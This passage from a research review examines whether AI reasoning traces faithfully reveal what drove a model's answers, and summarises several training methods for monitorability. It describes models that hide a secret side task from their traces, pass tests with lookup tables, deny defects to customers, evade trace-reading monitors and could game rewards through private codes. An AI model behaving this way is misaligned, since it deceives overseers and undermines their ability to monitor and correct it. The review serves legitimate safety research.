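Anthropic suspects that something similar has affected its own models. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview occasionally write text in their outputs that reads like a trace. Graders score this text along with the rest of the output, which may teach the model to write in the same presentable way in its actual traces. In SHADE-Arena, the share of attempts in which the trace referred to the secret side task fell from 74 percent for Opus 4.5 to 26 percent for Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the leaked reasoning may be partly responsible, but no experiment in the system card tests this explanation.

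### Inheritance between generations

The other cause Anthropic suggests is that it trained Opus 4.6 on traces from earlier models, mostly Opus 4.5. Developers often fine-tune a new model on its predecessors' reasoning before reinforcement learning, which is a form of distillation. The new model also learns to omit what its predecessors omitted, so the habit could pass from one generation to the next even after the developer has corrected the original mistake.

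Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview learned early in training from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their traces. Anthropic calls this the main indirect incentive it knows of for Mythos Preview's traces to look a particular way.

Developers can also add pressure when they choose which transcripts a model will be trained to imitate. For some of Mythos Preview's training data, Anthropic used filters that had access to the traces. Anthropic doesn't report what the filters removed, but a hypothetical example shows how such filtering could add pressure. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 transcripts, of which 60 contain a hack that the trace admits and 40 contain a hack that it doesn't. A filter removes 57 of the first group and 4 of the second. Hacking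 falls from 10 percent of the transcripts to about 4 percent, but the trace doesn't admit the hack in 36 of the 39 that remain. Nearly every example of hacking in the new model's training data is then also an example of not mentioning it.

Redwood Research notes that OpenAI also sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, and worries that flaws in those earlier models will be hard to find retroactively. Redwood finds it very plausible that inheritance and spillover each affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. It warns companies and activists against focusing too much on preventing training on traces, because that might not be enough.

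A commenter on the review argues that imitating traces could be harmful even if the earlier model was perfectly candid, because it might teach the new model that a trace ought to look nice. The commenter adds that a model without such examples might start from the style of ordinary outputs, which could be just as bad for faithfulness. If a model learns omissions by imitating traces, it should also be able to learn candor that way, so a developer could in principle choose unusually revealing traces for the next model to learn from.

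The only well-documented claim about inheritance is that Anthropic trains new models on old traces, which the company states itself. Neither its reports nor the review measures how much concealment new models inherit this way. Testing for this inheritance would require two copies of a model that start from different sets of traces and then go through the same reinforcement learning.

### What open-weight developers disclose

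Developers who release their models' weights often publish descriptions of the training as well. These show that some of them shape traces on purpose, though the descriptions leave many gaps. Reports on six models from 2025 contain the following:

| Model | Preparation of traces for imitation | Rewards that act on traces |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Removed mixed languages, long paragraphs and code blocks | Bonus for keeping to one language; harmlessness grader reads the trace |
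| Qwen3 | Removed guesswork, incomprehensible text and traces that contradict the answer | Unclear |
| MiniMax-M1 | Few details | Reward model scores the trace |
| GLM-4.5 | Combined text from three specialist models | Unclear |
| Llama Nemotron | Mixed long traces with tasks that need no reasoning | Accuracy and format; unclear for the later preference stage |
| Kimi K2 | Few details | Strong penalty on length |

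In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness, which scored only the output, and another for harmlessness, which scored the trace too. Korbak and colleagues warned about this kind of reward for inoffensive traces. MiniMax's reward model favored long traces. The model being trained learned to exploit this by writing more, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during training.

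Filters meant to improve quality can also discourage disclosure. Qwen's developers removed traces that showed signs of guessing, which makes sense if the goal is to teach sound reasoning. But this filter removes traces in which the model admits it guessed the right answer, and may keep those in which it writes a convincing derivation for its guess. The new model would then have fewer examples of admitting a guess.

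None of these reports shows that the practices made traces less faithful, and newer models from the same companies may have been trained differently. The practices still complicate research on faithfulness, much of which uses open models. Some of the wide variation Young found in how often these models acknowledge hints could have come from how each developer filtered or rewarded traces. Open models, unlike closed ones, have published weights, so researchers can test this by adding a single filter or reward and measuring what the traces stop mentioning.

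## Training traces to report what drove the answer

Several research groups have tried to train models to produce faithful traces. Some try to make the answer depend on the trace, or reward traces that help another model predict what the first will do. Others train the model to name whatever influenced its answer.

### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, start from the two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer, one through the trace and one that bypasses it. They want training to favor the route through the trace. With x for the prompt, r for the trace and y for the answer, they set three requirements for a faithful trace:

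- Sufficiency: H(y|r) is low, meaning that someone who has only the trace can be fairly sure of the answer.
- Completeness: I(x; y|r) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost nothing to what the trace already tells that person about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If two answers are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 90 percent and the other 10 percent, it is about 0.47 bits.

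To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the trace to a separate model and calculate the entropy of its answer. For completeness and necessity, they calculate how much a tiny change in the network's representation of each token would affect the loss on the answer. Suppose these effects add up to 2 for the prompt, 7 for the trace and 1 for the answer's own tokens. The prompt's share is then 20 percent and the trace's share is 70 percent. The prompt's share should be low if the trace is complete, and the trace's share should be high if the trace is necessary.

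These measures agreed with a hint test on two models. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 percent of the time and a 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model 54.3 percent, and all three measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. An alternative measure of necessity, based on hiding the trace from the answer, ranked the two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues' preferred measures also have a weakness, because they capture only the effect of very small changes.

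The training method keeps the attempts and rewards of ordinary outcome training and changes only how each update affects the weights. Of the four versions tested, the most consistent was CoT Gradient, which updates the weights only through the network's processing of the trace's tokens. A wrong answer still affects the update, but training can't directly strengthen the processing at the answer's tokens, where the model could learn a shortcut from the prompt.

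The researchers first trained a small model on arithmetic problems whose prompts included a professor's guess that was right 75 percent of the time. Under ordinary outcome training, the model increasingly copied wrong guesses and rarely mentioned the guess in its trace. All four versions made the model mention the guess much more often. With CoT Gradient, the model was also much more accurate when the guess was wrong.

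On a code-repair task, the models learned to pass the visible tests with a lookup table of the tests' expected outputs. CoT Gradient didn't stop this, but the table usually appeared in the trace as well as in the final program. In one example, the model writes in the trace that the code doesn't handle empty input, then writes out the table. A monitor could spot the table in the trace, but it could also find it in the program, and the model never says in the trace that it is cheating.

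The most informative test used ordinary math problems with no hints in training. When the researchers later added wrong hints, a model trained with CoT Gradient followed them about as often as a model with ordinary training. But its traces continued to reveal the hints, while the other model's traces revealed them less and less as training went on.

A model could meet all three requirements without disclosing what drove its answer. Suppose it copies 408 from an answer key, writes "the result is 408" in its trace, and takes its answer from that line. The trace determines the answer, the prompt adds nothing further, and changing the 408 in the trace would change the answer, but the trace doesn't mention the key. In the arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues counted a trace as mentioning the guess if it contained the guessed number, so they would have counted this trace too.

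### Making the trace usable by other models

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, reward a model for writing reasoning that others can continue. Their method, REMUL, cuts the model's trace after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines. Three other models, the listeners, receive the question and each shortened trace, finish the reasoning and give an answer. The reward is the number of these nine answers that match the original model's answer y:

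R = Σ_i Σ_j 1(y_ij = y)

Here y_ij is listener i's answer after cut j. The matching answer can be wrong, so the researchers train the model to answer correctly in a separate stage, with a loss on the answer tokens only.

They trained on 1,250 reasoning questions without hints and tested on four other question sets. The table gives Qwen3-14B's averages over the four sets. The last column shows how much accuracy drops when the researchers insert mistakes into the trace, so a higher number means the answers depend more on the trace.

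| Training | Accuracy | Hint cited when it changed the answer | Sensitivity to inserted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.697 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.680 |
| Reward for matching listeners | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.739 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8% | 63.7% | 0.697 |
| REMUL (matching, then separate answer training) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.728 |
| Reward for citing hints | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.672 |

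REMUL's gains are modest but appear in every column. Adding the two rewards together worked badly because the score for correct answers stopped improving. The choice of listeners also mattered. On one of the two sets the researchers checked, the model trained with one randomly chosen listener instead of three cited hints slightly less often than it had before training.

The easiest way to game this reward would be to state the answer in the first few lines, since the listeners could then repeat it. Training on answer-conditioned rationales encouraged the same habit. REMUL doesn't seem to have done so, because the model generally needed more of its trace to answer correctly after training. But the reward gives the model no reason to disclose a hint. The listeners see the whole prompt, so if a professor's opinion in the prompt sways them too, they will match the model's answer whether or not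 the trace mentions the professor.

### Making the trace informative about the output

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues reward traces for carrying information about the output that follows. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Suppose a model answers a question "yes" in half its attempts and "no" in the other half. Someone who knows only the question has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. Now suppose the model writes two kinds of trace equally often, one about cost and one about speed. It says "yes" 90 percent of the time after the first and 10 percent of the time after the second. Seeing the trace reduces the uncertainty to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between the trace and the answer is 0.53 bits. If the model said "yes" half the time after either kind of trace, the mutual information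 would be zero.

For attempt i out of n at the same prompt, the reward is:

R_i = (1/|y_i|) [log p(y_i|x,r_i) − log((1/n) Σ_k p(y_i|x,r_k))]

The bracket compares the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after all n traces, and |y_i| is the output's length in tokens. This reward has nearly the same form as Quiet-STaR's, but it scores a trace by how well it predicts the model's own output instead of existing text. In the example, a "yes" after a trace about cost gets a reward of log₂(0.9/0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a "no" gets −2.32. The average reward is 0.53 bits, which is the mutual information between trace and output.

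The researchers cap the reward for the most informative traces so that training concentrates on the others. They use no labels for good or bad behavior and no feedback from a monitor.

#### The problem of a private code

A model could earn this reward by starting every trace that leads to "yes" with "Well" and every trace that leads to "no" with "So". The trace would then carry a full bit of information, but a reader who didn't know the code would learn nothing. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the trained model's outputs can differ from the original model's outputs after the same trace. They measure the difference as:

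D = Σ_y p_new(y|x,r)² / p_old(y|x,r) − 1

If the original model said "yes" half the time after "Well", raising that to 60 percent gives a D of 0.04, and raising it to 100 percent, as the code requires, gives a D of 1. The limit in their coding experiment was 0.4, which rules out the full code. Some of their other experiments used a limit of 1, which would only just allow it in this simple case.

The limit also can't prevent a model from writing its intended output in the trace, in words that keep their ordinary meaning. Such a trace is highly informative about the output, but it adds very little for a monitor that can already see the output.

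In their earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues show why more information about the output may not help a monitor. With b for a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats, they split the total in two:

I(y; r|x) = I(b; r|x) + I(y; r|x,b)

Training could raise the total information from 1.5 to 2.3 bits while the information about cheating falls from 0.5 to 0.3, for instance if traces described a program's layout in more detail and its purpose in less. Anwar and colleagues point out that even when the information is there, a monitor may be unable to extract it or may apply the wrong test to it.

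#### Results on degraded and ordinary models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose traces they had deliberately made worse. They had trained one of them to pass visible programming tests while evading a monitor that read its trace. The table shows how it did on new problems before and after the new training:

| Training | Cheats | Solves the problem | Cheats the monitor catches | False alarms |
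|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, no limit on D | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the limit | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

The monitor still missed most of the remaining cheats, but the model cheated far less often, so undetected cheating fell from about 85 percent of attempts to about 17 percent. Much of this drop came from a change in the model's behavior. When the researchers gave the new traces to the old model, it solved 47.6 percent of the problems, almost as many as the new model. Training had produced traces that lead to honest programs. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement, as opposed to revelation, in which the behavior stays the same and the trace starts to expose it.

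They trained another model on invented documents until it denied product defects to customers and hid its reasoning from a monitor. Their method reduced the denials from 55.6 to 24.5 percent of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1 percent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 percent.

The third model had learned to write shorter traces, which lowered a judge's rating of how complete and readable they were. On graduate-level science questions, the method recovered 56.3 percent of the loss in rating while keeping 80.2 percent of the reduction in length. On competition math, it recovered only 23.6 percent of the loss. The size of this recovery is uncertain because the scores in the paper conflict. In a separate comparison, the recovered model scored 3.465 out of 4 on the science questions, slightly below the 3.480 reported elsewhere for the model before recovery. The two figures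 may come from different rounds of judging.

The method also helped a model that had not been degraded. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points better at predicting from a partial trace whether the response would be safe. The evidence that answers came to depend more on the traces is weaker. On the science questions, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 41.9 to 45.5 percent, but this increase is within the margin of error. The traces also became much longer, which gave them more chances to contain such a passage.

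### Training a model to name what influenced it

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward a model for mentioning a factor only if the factor changed its answer. In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but say that Jordan wanted to take credit when the researchers insert the word "secretly". The explanation earns a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or leaves out one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the insertions in the training data had changed the answer, so always mentioning them would earn no more than never mentioning them.

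The researchers measured the correlation between whether an insertion mattered and whether the model mentioned it. The correlation would be 0.66 if the model mentioned 83 of 100 insertions that mattered and 17 of 100 that didn't.

They first used ordinary fine-tuning to teach two 8-billion-parameter models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, but the models still didn't mention those influences when they explained their answers. Reinforcement learning on the explanations taught them to, with correlations of 0.404 to 0.536 for single words and 0.607 to 0.664 for opinions such as "my teacher believes the answer is A". The paper gives the same two figures for opinions in both experiments, so one pair may be a mistake.

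The training carried over to new sets of questions but hardly at all from one kind of insertion to the other. The best result for that transfer was a correlation of 0.178, from a Llama model trained on single words and tested on opinions.

The models may have learned which insertions usually matter instead of learning to detect what affected them. For example, "secretly" changes the meaning of Jordan's story for almost any reader. Nisbett and Wilson made the same point about people's correct explanations. A useful control would be to train a second model on the same data and see whether it predicts the first model's influences as well as the first model does. Cheah and colleagues also calculated which insertions mattered using the models before training, so those labels could have become outdated as the models changed.

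#### Editing traces to include the influence

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model on traces edited to acknowledge a cue that had influenced its answer. They first found questions on which a cue changed the model's answer without appearing in its trace. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the trace the model had written when the cue was absent, so that it acknowledged the cue and ended in the answer the cue pointed to. The training data included two kinds of cue.

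They then put the model through reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers suggested by cues, including five kinds that the edited traces hadn't covered. For comparison, they trained one copy without any preparation and another that had first learned to ignore cues. These are the results for the five new kinds:

| Preparation | Cue disclosed before reinforcement learning | Cue disclosed afterward | Responses that were undisclosed hacks afterward |
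|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Trained to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| Trained to disclose cues | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Every copy learned to follow the cues almost every time, so training a model to ignore them gave no lasting protection and made the hacking harder to see. The rise from 43 to 94 percent fits the earlier formula for outcome training. Writing a line such as "the professor suggests B" makes the model more likely to choose B, which earned the reward here. Training strengthens a useful line faster if the model already writes it fairly often, because the factor q(1 − q), where q is how often the model writes the line, is 0.25 at 43 percent and only 0.07 at 8 percent.

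This result depends on the reinforcement learning not penalizing disclosure. If a grader had marked down traces that mentioned the cue, as in the experiment by Baker and colleagues, the same process could have removed the habit. Another model wrote the edited traces, so although the statement about the cue is true, the reasoning around it isn't a record of how the Llama model reached its answer.

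#### Predicting the answer to a changed question

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards traces for passing the teacher's check described earlier, which uses an explanation to predict the answer to a changed question. The model answers a question that contains a cue. Another model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer and predicts what the first model would say without the cue. The trace counts as faithful if the prediction is right. When a trace fails, the model being trained rewrites it until the simulator predicts correctly, for up to ten tries. Training then makes the successful traces more probable and the failed ones less probable.

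In one prompt, the user asks whether it was unacceptable to eat a husband's last donut and says they think it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with the user and gave a general argument about minor offenses. After training, the model wrote in its trace that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but would adjust its response to the user's view.

Hase and Potts score the simulator by the square root of the monitorability score defined earlier. Training raised this result by about 35 points for the open model gpt-oss-120b on general-knowledge questions with cues. On a set of logic questions, the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator caught rose from 12 to 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. Telling a model about the test in its prompt helped, but much less than training did.

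The method also worked on persuasive cues left out of training. For cues that argue against an option, such as a fake code comment marking one as incorrect, the score rose only from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for cues that argue for an option. Training on broader changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least", also produced small gains of about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, those gains came from more predictable answers rather than better traces.

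All the questions had two options, which makes the simulator's task easy. If the trace says that the cue changed the answer, the answer without the cue must be the other option. A model could therefore make that answer predictable by adding one stock sentence to an otherwise misleading argument. It would still have to add the sentence in the right cases, so the training does teach it to report when the cue changed its answer, but doesn't make the rest of the trace accurate.

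### Asking for a report after the answer

A trace used as an explanation has to report what drove the answer as well as improve it, and training for one purpose can interfere with the other. A developer could instead leave the trace alone and ask for a separate report after the model answers.

A report written after the answer can't have contributed to it, which is the obvious objection to relying on one, but it can describe influences that never passed through the trace. A monitor that relied only on text that contributed to the answer would miss some influences unless the model did all its reasoning in writing. No model does, since even reading the prompt involves a large amount of unwritten computation. Cheah and colleagues trained this kind of later report, since their models wrote each explanation after the answer had been fixed.

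OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this idea, in which a model learns to report when it has broken an instruction or taken an unintended shortcut. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to give such a confession on request, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the work.

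The confession earns a reward only for honesty. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the researchers compare it to an "anonymous tip line" that lets the informant keep the profits of the crime. If a model cheats on a task and earns 1 point, it keeps that point and can earn another by confessing. A penalty on the trace instead takes away the model's reward for cheating if the trace reveals the cheating.

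A judge still has to decide whether a confession is honest. Suppose a model cheats 100 times and earns a point each time the judge rates its report honest. The judge can independently establish the cheating in 70 cases but believes a denial in the other 30. Confessing every time earns 70 points and denying every time earns 30, so a model that treats all cases alike does better by confessing. A model that can tell which cases the judge will catch earns 100 points by confessing to those and denying the rest. The researchers expect models to find honesty easier and argue that this reward is harder to hack than an ordinary task reward. That is plausible when cheating is fairly easy to verify, but confessions would be most valuable when it is hard to verify.

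Separate reports are also unreliable at baseline, since the models that Hao and colleagues questioned usually gave a false reason for their answers. The honesty reward could also affect the trace.

### Transfer, accuracy and approval

The methods with published measurements differ in how far their gains extend, what they cost in accuracy, and what the training signal checks:

| Method | Influences or questions absent from training | Accuracy | What the signal checks |
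|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (CoT Gradient) | Traces kept revealing new hints | About the same as ordinary outcome training | The final answer |
| Sivakumaran and colleagues (REMUL) | Small rise in hints cited | Slightly higher, after separate answer training | Whether other models reach the same answer |
| Anwar and colleagues (information reward) | Smaller gains on new question sets | About the same or higher | The model's own probabilities |
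| Cheah and colleagues | Good on new questions, weak on a new kind of influence | Not measured | Whether the insertion changed the answer |
| Turpin and colleagues | Large rise in disclosure of new cues | 73% before, 70% after | Similarity to edited traces |
| Hase and Potts | Good for persuasive cues, poor for dissuading ones | Usually 1 to 2 points lower | Whether a simulator predicts the model's behavior |

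The accuracy losses are small, but most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters and questions with short, checkable answers. Successful transfer was also mostly from one obvious cue to another. None of the experiments shows that a model trained to mention a professor's opinion would disclose a tendency trained into its weights, like the preference for Gemini's responses in Yan and Hewitt's experiment.

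Rewarding traces that look innocent to a monitor led to obfuscation in OpenAI's experiment, and none of the six methods does this. CoT Gradient and the information reward are the furthest from doing so, since no other model reads the traces during training. REMUL and counterfactual simulation use other models as readers, but compare the readers' answers with what the trained model does, so a convincing but false account gets no reward if it leads the simulator to the wrong prediction. According to Anwar and colleagues, earlier attempts to reward a monitor's accuracy directly had produced limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a verdict of right or wrong provides little information about how to improve a trace.

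Anwar and colleagues conclude that developers should train models for monitorability in a separate stage, instead of only protecting it from damage. Their results and those of Turpin and colleagues support this for the failures both groups tested. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether the gains would survive further training or renewed pressure to evade a monitor.

The last row of the REMUL table provides the strongest evidence for the opposite worry, that a model can meet any such target in appearance only. When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded their model directly for citing hints, it cited them in 78.4 percent of the relevant cases, more than under any other kind of training. But its answers became less sensitive to mistakes in its trace, and its accuracy fell by almost 5 points. A developer who measured only how often the model cited hints would have chosen this version as the most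 faithful.

The researchers could see the problem because they had a test that was not used in that training. A developer who trains on hints can likewise check the result by inserting mistakes into traces, or by testing kinds of influence that were not included in training. If the developer later trains on those tests, they will need new ones.
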